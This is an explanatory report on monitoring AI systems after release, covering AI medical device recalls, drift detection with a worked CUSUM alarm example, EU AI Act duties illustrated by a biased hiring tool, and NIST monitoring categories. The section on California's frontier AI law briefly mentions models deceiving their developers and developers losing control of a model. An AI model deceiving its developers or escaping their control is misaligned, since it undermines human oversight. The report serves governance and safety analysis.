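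Harm tends to emerge sooner when approval rests on less evidence. The FDA can grant accelerated approval to promising drugs for serious illnesses before their makers have shown a definite benefit. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* examined 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions added warnings to the label, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons.

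Companies have recalled about one AI device in 20, while regulators or manufacturers have taken safety action on a third of new medicines. This difference does not show that AI devices are safer, because the two figures count different things and regulators had watched most of the medicines for far longer. The median time to an AI recall, 458 days, is likely to rise because it excludes recalls that have yet to happen.

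Years of trouble-free use are less reassuring for an AI device than for a drug, because the device's software, patients and users can all change. A drug's molecule stays the same, so a side effect discovered after seven years was usually there from the start.

### Looking for faults without waiting for a report

A registry is a database that records every patient treated with a product and what happened to them. Surgeons have long used registries to compare artificial joints. Because a registry includes the patients who did well, it shows how many people were treated, which incident reports do not. Researchers can therefore calculate the rate of problems for each hospital and each version of a device. Registries are expensive to run, though, and they cover only the outcomes their designers chose to record.

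Scheduled revalidation is cheaper. A hospital or manufacturer tests the model on recent cases at fixed intervals, much as it did before adoption. If a sudden fault is equally likely to begin at any time, annual revalidation leaves it undetected for six months on average, and quarterly revalidation for about six weeks. Babic and colleagues recommend checks for instability and quarterly updates from manufacturers on changes to a model's training data and conditions of use. Lee and colleagues suggest that some clearances could expire unless the manufacturer provides confirming evidence.

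Hospitals can also monitor continuously for drift. Tests on a model's inputs don't need a correct diagnosis to compare against, so they are quick and can run on every case. Such a test might have detected immediately that the Toronto kidney model was receiving PNG files instead of JPEGs. But a change in inputs may be harmless, and concept drift can make a model worse while its inputs look normal. To detect a loss of accuracy, someone has to establish the correct diagnosis for at least a sample of cases.

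### A worked example of false alarms and delay

Suppose a hospital uses AI to read X-rays, and a specialist checks 100 randomly chosen readings each week. The AI normally misreads 10% of X-rays. By chance, the specialist will find more than 10 errors in some weeks and fewer in others, so the hospital must decide how many errors should trigger an investigation. If the chance of reaching that number in any week is *q*, the average wait for an alarm is 1/*q* weeks. The table gives this wait for three thresholds, when the true error rate is still 10% and after it has risen to 15%.

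| Errors needed for an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 18 | 100 weeks | 4.2 weeks |
| 20 | About 10 years | 9.4 weeks |

If the AI reads 1,000 X-rays a week, the rise causes 50 additional errors every week. Waiting for 20 errors instead of 15 would allow about 380 more of these errors before the alarm. But if the hospital uses 50 such tools, a threshold of 15 would produce three to four false alarms a week, and staff might start to dismiss them, as nurses do with poor sepsis alerts. A threshold of 20 would produce about one false alarm every ten weeks.

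The hospital can improve the trade-off by checking more cases. With 400 readings a week and a threshold of 56 errors, false alarms would occur about once in three years and the average delay would be 1.4 weeks, but the specialist would have four times as much work.

It can also make better use of the same 100 readings by adding up evidence from several weeks. In a method called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), the hospital keeps a running total of how far each week's errors exceed a reference value. If *x* is this week's number of errors and the reference value is 12.5, halfway between the normal 10 and the worrying 15, then

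new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + *x* − 12.5)

The total stays near zero in normal weeks but grows by about 2.5 a week on average after the rise. By a rough calculation, an alarm set at a total of about 10 would give one false alarm a decade and detect the rise in four to five weeks. The single-week test takes twice as long at the same rate of false alarms.

These figures depend on the specialist being right and on the errors being independent. They also count all errors together, which can hide the most important ones. In the English X-ray trial, 0.6% of X-rays came from patients with lung cancer, so a random sample of 100 would usually include at most one of them. To check 100 cancers, specialists would have to review nearly 17,000 X-rays or find the cases through a cancer registry some months later. When alerts lead to treatment, the treatment also distorts the measured accuracy,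 and a drift test could raise an alarm because patients were getting better.

### What hospitals and the FDA are doing

There is little good evidence on how many hospitals monitor their AI after adopting it. The slow replacement of Epic's first sepsis model suggests that many do not check even a widely criticized tool.

Marcus Schabacker, who runs the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, doubts that a doctor's nominal review of AI output offers much protection. If a radiologist glances at each X-ray after the AI has read it, the hospital still does not know how often the glance catches a serious error. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), Schabacker urges hospitals to decide before adopting a device how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take it offline.

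The FDA has acknowledged the problem but has imposed few new requirements. In draft guidance from January 2025, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the agency warned that performance may degrade over time and said that manufacturers should generally have a monitoring plan. It also asked for comments on how to measure performance in use. According to *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, current testing methods give a basic understanding of a device but "do not effectively predict" how it will behave in real-world settings.

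Industry groups replied that the FDA should rely on manufacturers' existing controls, such as handling complaints and correcting faulty products (RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). This would spare companies a second set of procedures. It could work if companies used those controls to collect accuracy data from hospitals, but a company that waits for complaints will miss the same gradual and group-wide faults that MAUDE misses.

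In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for views on monitoring, among other subjects (FDA, 2026). The agency received more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*). On October 1, it listed finalizing its 2025 draft guidance among its priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The most concrete step is a contract to monitor AI devices in use, which ECRI (2026) announced on December 3. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, writes that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards, but will be recruiting hospitals until March 2027. More than 1,600 authorized AI devices are already available. ECRI also now accepts reports about AI through its existing network for reporting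 device problems.

If the data include how often hospitals use each device, the project could supply the incident rates that MAUDE cannot. But the hospitals that volunteer are likely to have enough staff to monitor AI well, and a device that performs safely there may do worse in a hospital where nobody is checking it.

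## Legal duties to monitor AI after release

ECRI's project depends on hospitals that volunteer, and the FDA's reporting rules cover only medical devices. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers AI in hiring, lending, welfare and many other fields. It requires companies to plan how they will monitor these systems and to report serious incidents, but in July 2026 the EU postponed most of the Act's rules for such systems. As of December 2026, a company can sell a biased hiring tool in Europe without a clear duty under the Act to look for the bias, although older laws against discrimination still apply.

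### Duties before and after release

Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organization that uses it.

Article 9 requires the provider to identify and reduce the system's known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks before release. The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that departs from the system's purpose but could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It must then show, through a conformity assessment, that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as training data, accuracy and human oversight. Makers of hiring tools do this assessment themselves. Among the sensitive uses in the Act's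 Annex III, which include hiring, outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems such as face recognition, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The Act uses the term "post-market monitoring" only for this work by the provider. The provider must also use the results in its risk management, so the duty to look for risks continues after release.

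Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets out what counts:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

A provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several EU countries. The national authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days, according to the copy of the law in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*.

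Deployers also have duties under Article 26. An employer that uses a system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and report serious incidents. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers, but not to ordinary private employers.

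### What applies in December 2026

The table shows when each duty starts for a new hiring tool. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the postponed rules start on August 2, 2028.

| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk management (Article 9)** | Provider | December 2, 2027 |
| **Conformity assessment (Article 43)** | Provider | August 2, 2026 on paper, but the requirements it checks start on December 2, 2027 |
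| **Oversight and monitoring in use (Article 26)** | Employer | December 2, 2027 |
| **Rights assessment (Article 27)** | Public employers and some others | December 2, 2027 |
| **Monitoring plan (Article 72)** | Provider | August 2, 2026 on paper |
| **Incident reports (Article 73)** | Provider | August 2, 2026 on paper |

The EU gave missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rule. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

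Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter from the postponed rules, and the amending law did not change their start date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* accordingly lists them as applying since August 2, 2026 to AI in some regulated products. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The monitoring plan is also part of the technical documentation, which providers of hiring tools do not have to prepare until December 2027. On the most natural reading, these providers have no enforceable duty to monitor before then, though a court could disagree.

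Many tools may remain exempt for longer. If a provider puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2, 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to it only if the provider later significantly changes its design. Selling one copy before that date is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

This exemption fits poorly with how AI systems go wrong in organizations. A hiring tool can become harmful without any change to its design, because recruiters start to rely on it or different people apply. The exemption also gives providers a reason to release early and avoid major redesigns. Its effect will depend on whether authorities count ordinary retraining as a significant change.

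### A hiring tool with a slow fault

Suppose a provider releases a CV-ranking tool in 2028, when all these duties apply. An employer with 40 offices receives 1,000 applications a year, half of them from women, who are as qualified as the men. The tool marks down career breaks, so only 80 of its 200 highest-ranked applicants are women. At first this does little harm, because recruiters read every CV and invite 50 women and 50 men to interviews. A year later, busy recruiters read only the top 200 CVs and invite half of those applicants, 40 women and 60 men.

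The provider could have found the skewed ranking before release by comparing scores for women and men. It could also have foreseen that recruiters would stop reading low-ranked CVs, since Article 14 of the Act mentions people's tendency to rely too much on AI. But the provider could not have known how soon this would happen or at how many offices. It might have only added a line to the manual telling recruiters to read every CV.

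After release, the tool's scores look the same as before, so a provider that monitors only scores will see nothing new. The employer has the interview records, but Article 26 requires it to monitor the tool based on the provider's instructions. If those instructions require tracking interview rates by gender, the employer will record the gap. If they cover only crashes and obvious errors, both companies will probably miss the gap.

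Across the whole company, 8% of women and 12% of men get interviews, but no single office could notice this gap, because each invites only two or three people a year. If women and men had equal chances, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about 4% of full-year figures and about 14% of half-year figures. The Act requires employers to keep the system's logs for at least six months, so an employer that keeps them only that long may not have enough data to tell a real gap from a chance one.

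A biased hiring tool can count as a serious incident. The Commission's draft gives the example of software that rejects qualified candidates because of their gender, used by an employer that pursues only the candidates the software passes. But the draft limits reporting to breaches that "significantly interfere" with rights on a large scale, and it is unclear whether ten fewer interviews for women a year would qualify. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) had already noted that the threshold for serious incidents is difficult to apply uniformly.

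The draft excludes incidents that result from users' wrong and unexpected use, so the provider might blame recruiters for ignoring the manual. That defence looks weak here because over-reliance is predictable. It might succeed if recruiters had used the scores for something the provider did not expect, such as setting salaries.

The 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day the provider learns of the incident, so it never starts if nobody sends the provider the interview figures. If the same bias affects applicants in three EU countries where the employer has offices, the breach may count as widespread, which would shorten the deadline to two days.

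Once the provider knows of a problem, it must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in ways that could obscure the cause. The rule is sensible because a quick repair can destroy evidence, as happened when OpenAI rebuilt its agents' shared service. A provider that needs to correct its hiring tool quickly should keep the old version and its logs.

The reporting duty also leaves out near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes AI incidents, which cause harm, from AI hazards, which could cause it. Article 73 requires a report only if a malfunction has led to one of the listed harms. The FDA's rules also cover some malfunctions that have not hurt anyone.

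### Foreseeability as a legal standard

Kolt and colleagues argue that the Act's definition of "systemic risk", a category for the most capable general-purpose models, largely ignores the unpredictable, cascading risks that complexity theory emphasizes. The definition covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety and society. They imagine AI controlling the water supply that cools data centres, which run other AI systems. The provider of the water controls could foresee a cooling failure but perhaps not which services elsewhere would stop. Article 9 uses the same foreseeability standard for high-risk systems, so the objection applies there too.

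The main reply is that liability and enforcement need a standard people can meet. If the law penalized a provider even for effects nobody could have anticipated, the provider could not comply by being careful, and a regulator could not distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not at fault, can compensate victims of unforeseeable accidents, but it does not specify what the company should check before release.

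A harm counts as "reasonably foreseeable" if a careful provider would have found it, so a company can't excuse itself by not looking. The standard therefore covers many of the harms that Bliss and colleagues call "willfully unforeseen".

Since December 2, 2026, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to systems made for other purposes if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must also correct misuse that people observe or report, so a provider may have to act on a kind of misuse it did not predict.

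This weakens the objection. So does the word "actual" in the definition that Kolt and colleagues criticize, because an effect that has already happened counts even if nobody foresaw it. Their argument remains strong for harm that spreads faster than anyone can respond, because evidence of actual effects would arrive too late. For such cases, they suggest considering how closely an AI system is connected to others. A regulator can count the services that depend on a model without knowing how the model will fail.

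Kolt and colleagues doubt that anyone can anticipate every contingency, so they do not want detailed rules for each one either. They see some value in open-ended standards, and "reasonably foreseeable" is one. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what regulators should do besides applying that standard.

### Whether the methods exist

A legal duty to monitor AI achieves little if nobody knows how to do it. Rao and colleagues report in their NIST paper that best practices and tested methods are still at an early stage. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding others through citations and participants' suggestions. The paper is therefore a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but the researchers did not test which methods work.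 They also focused on generative AI, so their findings may apply less well to a simple ranking tool.

The table applies NIST's six kinds of monitoring to the invented hiring tool.

| Kind of monitoring | What the companies might check | Would it reveal the interview gap? |
|---|---|---|
| **Functionality** | Whether the scores are still accurate | Not after release, because the scores have not changed |
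| **Operations** | Whether the service is available and fast | No |
| **Human factors** | How many low-ranked CVs recruiters open | It would reveal the cause |
| **Security** | Whether applicants can trick the tool | No |
| **Compliance** | Whether interview rates differ by gender | Yes, with a year's data from all offices |
| **Large-scale impacts** | Who finds work across many employers | Possibly, but only with data from outside the company |

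The two kinds of monitoring that are easiest to automate, functionality and operations, would miss the fault. Human-factors monitoring could warn the employer earliest, because recruiters would stop opening CVs before the interview figures could show a clear difference. Yet NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the paper, lists the shortage of research on feedback between people and AI as one of the gaps. For example, if the provider retrained the tool on recruiters' choices of whom to interview, the tool would learn from choices that its own ranking had influenced.

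Rao and colleagues also found five obstacles shared by all kinds of monitoring: a lack of trusted methods and tools, poor visibility into systems and incidents, the pace of change, organizational incentives, and limited resources. For the hiring tool, poor visibility is a bigger obstacle than a lack of methods, since comparing two interview rates takes only simple arithmetic. The provider has the main duty to analyse how the tool performs, but the employer has the figures. Incentives make this worse, because an employer that sends the provider evidence of discrimination may also create evidence against itself.

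NIST lists how often to monitor as an open question, and the Act largely leaves the answer to each provider's plan. The EU had planned to require a common template for these plans, but the July amendment replaced it with a voluntary one, due by September 2, 2027. A voluntary template lets providers adapt their plans to their products, but it will also make it harder for authorities to compare providers. The template may be published only three months before the rules for hiring tools start.

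### Frontier models and linked data

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the office. It argues that the Act required a report in that case but might not require one in future cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

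California has a comparable law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law mainly covers extreme events, such as deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. It would not cover a biased hiring tool, however many people the tool affected. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have counted as a critical safety incident only if it met the law's narrow test for deception.

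Even complete incident reports would miss harm that arises from many organizations using the same system. Suppose ten employers each reject 70% of applicants at the first screening. If they judge independently, someone who applies to all ten has about a 3% chance of being rejected by all of them. If all ten use the same tool with the same settings, and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 70%. Each employer's rejection rate is unchanged, and unless the tool disadvantages a protected group, the employers may have no fundamental-rights breach to report.

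Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop propose in *Position* that governments collect and link information on where companies have built models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and other effects follow. With this data, a labour ministry could see that most employers in one industry rely on the same ranking model and check whether some applicants are being rejected everywhere they apply. Governments could also use the usage figures to estimate incident rates, which they can't do from incident reports alone.

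The proposal would be hard to carry out. Linked records could reveal business secrets and sensitive details about individuals, and companies would have to describe their systems in compatible ways. The data alone would not establish cause, because people whom one tool rejects everywhere might also struggle with human recruiters. To isolate the tool's effect, the ministry would need a comparison, such as similar applicants in places where employers use different tools.
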